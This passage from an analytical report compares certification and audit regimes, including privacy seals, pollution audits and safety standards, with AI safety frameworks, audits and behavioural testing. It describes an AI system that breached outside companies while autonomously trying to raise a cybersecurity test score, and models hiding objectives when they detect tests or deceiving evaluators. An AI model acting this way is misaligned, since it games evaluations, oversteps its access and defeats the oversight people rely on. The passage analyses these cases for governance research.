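A rival seal from BBBOnLine had a better record. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, but the numbers are so small that the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, certified sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. BBBOnLine also charged its members, but it examined them in more detail and required them to belong to a local business bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. This made approval slow, few sites joined, and the organisation eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

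Edelman suggests that customers are slow to recognize a worthless seal, so the reputation of its first members protects later ones, and sites still have a reason to pay for it. By SiteAdvisor's later tests, none of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified by January 2006. The seal seems to have attracted business. TRUSTe advertised a client's statement that it had increased registrations, while telling users in its own terms not to rely on the seal.

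Delve is an American start-up that uses AI to help companies obtain security and privacy certifications. In 2026, anonymous reports on Substack accused it of fraud. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, they allege that Delve produced identical audit reports, invented evidence of security controls and sent certification work to unaccredited firms abroad. Delve disputes this and says that its reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates. Several customers have said they are moving to competitors, and Delve's backer, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has dropped it, as reported in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Neither reaction proves the accusation. If the accusation is true, Delve's customers and everyone who relied on their certificates may have been deceived, and the customers would have had no reason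 to make up for the missing controls.

### Hospitals that bought security technology

Symbolic compliance is difficult to measure because it looks like real compliance from outside. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to detect it among American hospitals between 2005 and 2013. They matched 938 data breaches to a database that covered 5,882 hospitals by the final year, and counted how many security technologies each hospital had, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners. They then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time.

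Angst and colleagues interpret one group of hospitals as substantive adopters, which build new technology into their daily work, and the other as symbolic adopters, which have it partly for appearances. In the symbolic group, having more security technology was associated with a breach risk that rose year after year. In the substantive group, the risk rose at first and then roughly levelled off. By 2013, the model's estimated yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Only about 2% of hospitals reported a breach that year, so a gap that large can apply only to a small minority of them.

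Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the technology. The model formed the groups from the breach records, so the difference in breaches between them is unsurprising. The names have some independent support, because most of the characteristics that Angst and colleagues expected of symbolic adopters predicted membership of that group. These hospitals tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller chains. But an old, small hospital may also have less money and fewer security specialists, which could lead to breaches even if its managers were sincere.

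Across all hospitals, those with more security technology had more breaches. An offset above 100% is only one possible explanation. Angst and colleagues suggest that advertised security may attract hackers or signal that a hospital has more data worth stealing. Hospitals with better monitoring might also detect breaches that others miss. The counting method matters too, because the study attributed a breach at a hospital chain to every hospital in the chain. This gave 515 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010, compared with 234 in an earlier study.

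### Regimes that reduced pollution and injuries

The clearest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator that covered 473 factories. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly.

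For a randomly chosen half of the factories, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some of them also audited factories under the old rules at the same time and were less truthful there, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from better auditors.

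The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. These factories looked dirtier on paper than those under the old system even though they had become cleaner, so the reform would have seemed a failure if judged by the number of passed audits. The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't establish how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement would achieve alone.

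More checking doesn't always reduce harm. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, in which the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen factories. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution hardly fell. The regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters and was already good at finding them. Most of the additional visits went to factories whose violations were too small to bring serious consequences.

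Workplace safety inspections that California assigned at random reduced injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected companies in high-injury industries with 409 similar companies that inspectors could have visited but didn't. Inspected companies went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival. Its injury data came from workers' compensation records, not from the inspectors. Because the state chose companies at random, the comparison also avoided the self-selection that makes TRUSTe's members hard to compare with other websites.

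Inspectors can order repairs and impose fines, but most certifiers can't, so a closer comparison for voluntary AI standards is OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required a management system but no particular result, and companies paid for their own certification. The evidence from websites might lead one to expect that it attracted the worst employers.

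The American evidence points the other way. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used government injury records for individual workplaces and found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification and that injuries fell further after they obtained it. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would exaggerate the benefit, because part of the difference existed before certification. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety records after certification at 211 American manufacturers. A much smaller study in Iran (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) found no clear improvement in injury rates. In all these studies, companies chose when to certify, so a new manager who cared about safety could have caused both the certification and the improvement.

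### What separates the two groups

| Regime | Who chose and paid the checker | How anyone would discover a false pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | The website | Mainly complaints from users | Certified sites were worse than others |
| Nimrod safety case | The ministry that operated the aircraft | Review by an independent adviser | Missed the fire risk |
| Gujarat audits, old rules | The factory | Little routine checking | Widespread false reports |
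| Gujarat audits, new rules | Researchers and regulator, from a central fund | Other engineers repeated measurements | Truer reports and less pollution |
| California inspections | The state | Injury claims, recorded separately | Fewer injuries |
| OHSAS 18001 | The company | Repeat audits and, in some countries, official injury records | Fewer injuries in American studies |

The Gujarat trial showed that payment by the audited firm makes auditors more lenient, but this can't be the whole explanation. Companies also paid for OHSAS 18001 certificates, and injuries still seem to have fallen. The Nimrod safety case had a nominally independent adviser but still missed the danger, because the adviser accepted the same paperwork and the same assumption as everyone else.

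The regimes differ more consistently in whether anyone checks a pass against the condition it is meant to certify. In Gujarat, an auditor who invented a reading knew that an engineer might measure the same chimney a few weeks later. A TRUSTe member could reasonably expect that nobody would test its claims. Workplace injuries are easier to notice than misuse of personal data, and employers bear part of their cost through insurance and lost work. This may explain why a management-system standard did better in workplaces than a privacy seal did on the web. Rare disasters provide the least feedback, because an unsafe aircraft can fly for decades before its record differs from a safe one's.

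A failed check must also have consequences. Angst and colleagues cite a study which found that American hospitals were more likely to adopt quality programmes in substance if they faced active inspection and enforcement. The second Gujarat experiment fits this pattern, since extra inspections achieved little where penalties were unlikely. But tougher penalties also need better protection against false reports, because a factory owner has a stronger motive to bribe the auditor if a true reading could close the factory.

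### Whether organisations took more risk afterwards

False assurance alone is not evidence of risk compensation, and most of these studies were not designed to detect whether anyone took more risk after a certificate or a passed check.

Benjamin Edelman's website study could not have shown whether sites became careless after receiving TRUSTe's seal, because SiteAdvisor tested each site only once and he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did at the time of the test. His finding that TRUSTe's membership got worse therefore means that worse sites joined. Customers may have taken more risks because of the seal, registering at sites they would otherwise have avoided, but the evidence for this is mostly certifiers' marketing and the fact that firms kept paying for certification.

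The Nimrod case is evidence against risk compensation, because the RAF had already begun to use the aircraft more heavily before work began on the safety case. The finished document gave people a reason to carry on as before, and they lost their best chance to find the fault. The result for the crew was as bad as if the document had encouraged riskier flights, but the remedy is different because a limit on additional flights would not have removed the danger from the existing ones.

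The Boeing battery comes closer to risk compensation. Engineers designed its enclosure believing that a failing cell would not affect its neighbours. If they would have built a stronger enclosure without the nail test, then false assurance from the test led them to reduce protection, which is risk compensation. Rae and Alexander report that the belief influenced the design, but they do not report what the engineers would have built without the test. The Deepwater Horizon crew also treated the pressure test as clearance for the next step, though they had planned that step before they ran the test.

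The regimes that worked give indirect evidence that any compensation was limited. The fall in injuries in California already includes any response by employers and workers to the inspections, and the inspected companies did not grow or shrink noticeably. Nobody had predicted how far injuries would fall if behaviour stayed the same, so the size of the offset is unknown, but it was below 100%. Inspections may also produce unusually little compensation, because they draw managers' attention to hazards and give them no certification to advertise. The Gujarat result is less informative about total harm, because Duflo and colleagues measured the concentration of pollutants in smoke and waste water, and a factory could lower that concentration while producing more.

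Growth after certification is the closest evidence in this research of a change in exposure. Lo and colleagues found that sales grew faster at companies with OHSAS 18001 certificates. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared companies certified to ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar uncertified ones in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

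If a company's injury rate falls by 5% while its workforce grows by 10%, it will have about 4.5% more injuries. But the extra workers might otherwise have worked for a competitor with a worse record, so injuries across the industry could still have fallen. The company may also have grown for reasons unrelated to feeling safe, since many large buyers accept only certified suppliers, and a company planning to expand has a good reason to get certified first.

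## How safety frameworks at frontier AI companies permit or prevent release

A frontier safety framework connects a safety check directly to an AI developer's decision to train or release a model. Companies that sought a workplace safety certificate, by contrast, could keep growing whether or not they got one.

### From a capability test to a release

Under a typical safety framework, the developer tests a new model for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold it chose in advance. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards the framework requires at that level. It then releases the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and otherwise holds it back.

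Anthropic adopted its safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of a major rewrite of its own framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Safeguards at this level include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The other thresholds concern help with entirely new weapons, AI systems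 with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research, including research on AI itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, including biological and chemical capability. Before release, a model with "high" capability in any of them needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, credits the company with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how certain the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

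Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The threshold for automated AI research is also hard to assess. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like.

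When Anthropic is unsure whether a model needs stricter safeguards, it applies them. This is cautious, but it means that uncertainty about a model normally leads to release with those safeguards rather than a decision to withhold it.

### Why better safeguards permit more capable models

A hypothetical developer will release a model only if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The developer has three models ready, and its safeguards stop a fixed share of the ways each one could cause a catastrophe.

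| Model | Added risk without safeguards | Safeguards stop 90% | Safeguards stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Advanced | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Most capable | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Without safeguards, the developer can release only the basic model. Once its safeguards stop 90% of disasters it can release the advanced one, and at 99% it can release the most capable one. If customers always switch to the best model on offer, the added risk is 0.05% every time. The highest risk a model may have before safeguards is

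permitted risk = limit ÷ (1 − share stopped)

so it rises from 0.1% without safeguards to 1% and then 10%. Compared with keeping the basic model and adding the safeguards to it, the offset is 100%. This follows from the developer's own release rule, so nobody has to feel safer or become careless for it to happen.

But if the developer would otherwise have released the most capable model with no safeguards, the same rule cuts the added risk from 5% to 0.05%. Much of the disagreement about frontier safety frameworks is about what developers would have released without them.

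Releasing more capable models as safeguards improve is sensible if the people exposed to the risk would accept the risk limit, the developer measures the risk correctly, and the better model brings worthwhile benefits. Drug regulators reason similarly when they approve a powerful drug only with precautions they wouldn't require for a mild one.

If the developer's risk limit is too high, better safeguards can leave the public worse off, which is the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues warn of. Suppose the public would accept an added risk of only 0.01% from the most capable model. When safeguards stop 90% of disasters, the developer withholds the model, so the public faces no risk from it. At 99%, the developer releases the model, and the risk is five times what the public would accept. The safeguards would have to stop 99.8% to bring the risk within the public's limit.

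Mistakes about safeguards also matter more as models become more capable. If safeguards believed to stop 99% of disasters stop only 90%, the most capable model adds a risk of 0.5%, five times the developer's limit. The same mistake with the basic model would leave the risk at 0.005%, far below the limit. As models improve, a developer relies less on its model's limited abilities and more on its safeguards continuing to work.

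Developers also set the risk limits themselves. Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, object to this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI. They contrast it with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, but thought that in a democracy engineers should only measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and that their safety language gives a "veneer of safety" to faster adoption. Their argument is strongest as an objection to companies choosing the limit. It doesn't show that a particular safeguard fails, or that companies would deploy less without the safety language.

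### What happens when a rival is less careful

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its policy now has one set of measures that it plans to take whatever other companies do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

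Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of the protections that more advanced models would need. A RAND report described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by writing easy requirements for its higher safety levels, but thought that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

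Anthropic deserves some credit for that candour, because it could have quietly weakened its definitions and kept the appearance of restraint. But it gave up the commitment before the commitment could prevent a release. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all other developers with models past that threshold can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. It makes no firm promise for a close race against rivals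 with weak protections, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. Models of AI races predict that the pressure to hurry is strongest in that situation.

OpenAI may change its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, according to *TechCrunch*'s *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

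Both companies rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other systems already pose. This reasoning is fairly strong for deliberate misuse, because someone who can get weapons advice from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second source. The reasoning is much weaker for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, since one company's uncontrollable system doesn't make another company's less dangerous. Each company that relaxes its safeguards can also give the next one grounds to do the same. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. This requirement makes the argument harder to use casually but doesn't limit how much absolute risk it can justify.

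### Three decisions and what might have happened otherwise

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but couldn't rule it out. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company had developed more accurate classifiers that screened both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic credits its safety policy with pushing it to build these classifiers, and found that it could run them at reasonable cost.

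Without the framework, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 in much the same form and at about the same time, but with weaker protection. Its rivals were selling competing models, and there is no public sign that fear of misuse would have kept Opus 4 off the market. If so, the framework lowered the risk, and there was very little risk compensation. But if the alternative was a strict rule against releasing such a model, the classifiers made the release possible.

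About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the classifiers, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. This is plausible for weapons advice, but a developer that writes its own standard can meet it by loosening the requirement instead of improving its safeguards.

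In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers need to "slow down enough to navigate" the current stage of development "safely". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

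The framework is less likely to have caused this delay. Amodei attributes the delay in training to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently decided to require, and the published policy left the company free to make that choice. Anthropic could have delayed without a framework, although three years of linking safeguards to training may have made the decision easier. Without the delay, pretraining would have started in November instead of January, and the resulting model might have reached customers about six weeks sooner.

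A six-week delay matters if, as Amodei writes, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, because a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that an employee would expose it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss, though rumours of a research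 breakthrough at the company may also have affected the price.

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally, so some exposure remains. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. After the wait, an unreleased model could still do a large share of a company's research.

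OpenAI paused model training in the summer of 2026 after an AI system breached the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs in an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause. OpenAI was responding to a visible failure, not a threshold it had set in advance, so it would presumably have paused even without its framework. The episode also reveals a weakness in the first step of every framework, because testing a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous if the system can reach the outside world during the test.

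### Whether frameworks create restraint or use it up

Critics argue that partial safety measures make dangerous development acceptable. An AI company needs talented staff, investors and the tolerance of governments, and all of them might hesitate if it openly built dangerous systems with no plan. Critics consider this public reluctance a more important restraint than the company's own, and they argue that a framework removes it by giving people a reason to go along. The framework's safeguards may work well for current models while the company uses the resulting money and trust to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

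*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes part of this case. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the statement and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They include Nobel laureates, advocates of a halt to AI development and at least one prominent advocate of speeding it up, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should have done instead. The removal of the pause commitment supports the charge about pledges, but the statement does not measure whether the company's reputation for safety led to more dangerous development.

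Defenders reply that the public was never going to stop AI development, and that a framework matters because it makes the company building powerful models do safety work it would otherwise postpone. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function". Its main example is the ASL-3 classifiers, and it has since met other targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers in October 2026, almost three months early. Critics could accept all this and answer that the same system will help to justify the next release.

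Amodei also argues that careful companies push their rivals to improve, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. California, New York and the European Union now require the most advanced developers to publish some kind of safety framework. This is evidence that the documents are spreading, but it is less clear how much the safeguards behind them are spreading, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer.

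In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the recruiting effect is real but argues that, by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages others both to copy its precautions and to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, so the trade-off seems poor to him.

A commenter on the forum post about the training delay uses illustrative figures to make the defenders' argument. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic dropping out lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. This comparison holds only if Anthropic's presence doesn't change how fast everyone moves. If its presence sped up the race so much that Anthropic's own chance fell from 80% to 55%, the world would have been better off without it, even though Anthropic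 was still the most careful company in the race.

### What evidence from inside the companies would settle

Public announcements describe what a company did, but the dispute is about what it would have done without its safety framework. The most useful internal record would be each model's release plan from before anyone knew the test results. If managers had already set a launch date and the framework made them postpone it or add protections, the defenders are right about that model. If managers had planned to withhold the model because of its dangers and scheduled a launch only after the safeguards passed, the approval led to the release, as the critics expect.

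Companies could collect better evidence by asking executives to write down, before testing begins, what they would release if the framework didn't exist. An outside reviewer could keep the answers sealed until after the decision. Executives might give answers that make them look good, so the reviewer would also need sales forecasts, customer contracts and plans for using computing power, which are harder to alter for that purpose.

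Plans for the next model matter as much as the current release. If a developer starts training a more capable system earlier than planned each time its safeguards do well, risk compensation occurs at the training stage, and a study of release dates would miss it. A reviewer should also compare the date of every change to a threshold or security standard with the date the company learned that a model might not meet it. A revision made months before any relevant test is more likely to reflect ordinary learning than one made days before a launch.

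None of this would show whether a safety reputation attracts money and staff that would otherwise have gone to less dangerous work. Researchers would need to know why investors and employees chose the company and what they would have done without its safety promises. Surveys of people who turned down job offers would help, since Amodei's account of the Race to the Top depends on what those candidates and their other prospective employers did next.

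Some outsiders may soon be able to examine whether Anthropic's safety policy affects its release decisions. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and the evaluation group METR has already reviewed part of one of its risk reports. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it follows its policy. That review covers only procedure, so it could confirm that Anthropic completed every required step before a release without examining whether the release would have happened without the policy.

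## What AI audits, certificates and human review can vouch for

It is useful for an auditor to confirm that a developer followed its own procedures, but customers and executives may take this to mean that the developer's system is safe. Most checks that organisations use on AI can be misread in the same way.

### Certificates for management systems

To certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, auditors first read its documents and then check whether staff do what the documents describe. They look for a risk assessment, an assessment of how each AI system could affect people, and a routine for correcting failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

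The standard sets no maximum error rate. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable and may leave out any control in the standard's annex if it can justify the omission. It also chooses what the certificate covers, which may be a single product.

Suppose the retailer with the complaints agent is certified. Before its managers let the agent edit customer records, they write a risk assessment and name someone to monitor the results. An auditor could find everything in order even if the agent then damages twice as many records as before. The auditor should object if the managers ignored the damage, but the standard doesn't require them to reverse the decision.

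A company that has to record its AI failures will probably notice problems sooner than one that doesn't. Workplace safety standards of the same type as ISO/IEC 42001 seem to have reduced injuries in American companies, so the AI standard shouldn't be dismissed as paperwork. But it dates only from December 2023, and no one seems to have studied yet whether it reduces AI incidents. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025. A bank buying Anthropic's models can reasonably infer from the certificate that the company has a working process for managing risk, but not how often a particular model will make a mistake with the bank's accounts.

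### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, a law on hiring software, since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that these audits measure only whether a tool favours some groups over others by race and gender. A job seeker who sees the words "bias audit" might assume that it also checked for discrimination against older or disabled applicants.

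The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 40 of 200 applicants who didn't state their gender. In the extreme case, all 200 are women, so the tool selected 220 of 600 women and the ratio drops to 0.73. An auditor who leaves out applicants with missing data would still report 0.9.

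For the 2024 study, students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and did not conclude that all the employers without published audits were breaking the law.

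The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Most of them showed ratios above the 0.8 threshold, but an employer with a worse result had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it. The 14 reports may therefore not be representative of hiring software in general.

New York's state comptroller, who audits public agencies, later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but when the auditors made 12 test calls to its helpline, operators sent only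 three to the right place.

The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its rules have required employers to give notice of AI use and banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there can complete all the paperwork and still break the law if its tool discriminates.

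### What a behavioural test can't rule out

Developers and outside evaluators mostly test advanced models by giving them tasks and examining the output. This works well for finding dangerous capabilities, because if a model designs a working cyberattack, it has that capability. It is much harder to establish from output alone that a model has no hidden objective.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of careful behavioural testing can close this gap. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same record as a model with nothing to conceal. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If each test had an independent 1% chance of exposing one, 1,000 clean tests would reduce that estimate to less than one in 100,000. If the model can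 recognise every test and hide any such objective, the estimate should stay at 10% however many tests it passes. The evaluator may not know which case applies, and there is evidence that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile when outsiders can't reproduce the check behind it or when the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A fragile claim may still be true. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, comparing the model access each seems to presuppose with the access outside evaluators normally get. Singapore's testing programme, AI Verify, did best because it breaks many of its requirements into questions that ordinary tests can answer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, did worst among their main examples. Like an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, it addresses catastrophic risk,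 but it drops that bill's requirement for a third-party safety assessment.

The title of the paper somewhat overstates what the law demands. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer may be able to comply through documents and its own tests, without proving that its model has no hidden objective. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. Their argument is stronger as a warning against taking a compliance document as proof that a model is trustworthy.

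They want lawmakers to state what behavioural tests can establish and to set different standards of evidence for hidden properties. They also want evaluators to look inside models, and propose a trial of how this could work. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of evidence:

- A probe, which is a simple statistical tool, reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt is one the model should refuse.
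- Researchers disable parts of the model to find which ones produce the refusal.
- A comparison with the model before safety training shows whether that training created the mechanism.

An independent verifier would reproduce this evidence on secure hardware, to keep the model's weights secret, and would publish the result even if the attempt failed. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores.

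Some evidence suggests that internal checks can detect what a model's behaviour conceals. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, a probe monitoring a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. Scale is a larger difficulty. Seth and Sankarapu think simpler forms of the trial are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that secure hardware can't yet run the full set of checks on the largest models.

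Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that a developer could train a model to produce the expected internal pattern, so evaluators would replace one kind of false assurance with another. They answer that three separate kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the trial fails, governments should stop asking developers for claims that nobody can support. Engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI models do, and physics limits what an aircraft can do, which weakens others' objection that aviation regulators manage well with tests and safety arguments.

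### Matching an auditor's confidence to the access given

An auditor's access also determines how much a favourable report is worth. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of decisions by its AI agent, and 300 contain a serious breach of policy. If the company selects ten records for the auditor, it can easily choose ten clean ones. If the auditor draws ten at random, the chance that all are clean is only about 3%, but the audit report could describe ten clean records in the same words either way.

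In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had significantly deceived them.

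Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1, which they recommend as a starting point for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Readers should therefore assume that any audit from 2026 could have missed deliberate deception, however thorough it seems.

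Audits also go out of date, because a company may change a model, the software around it or its monitoring within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding include the conditions under which it remains valid, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the retailer, an audit of an agent that drafts letters would lapse as soon as the agent could edit records. This helps guard against risk compensation, because managers couldn't use an old approval to justify a new, more dangerous use.

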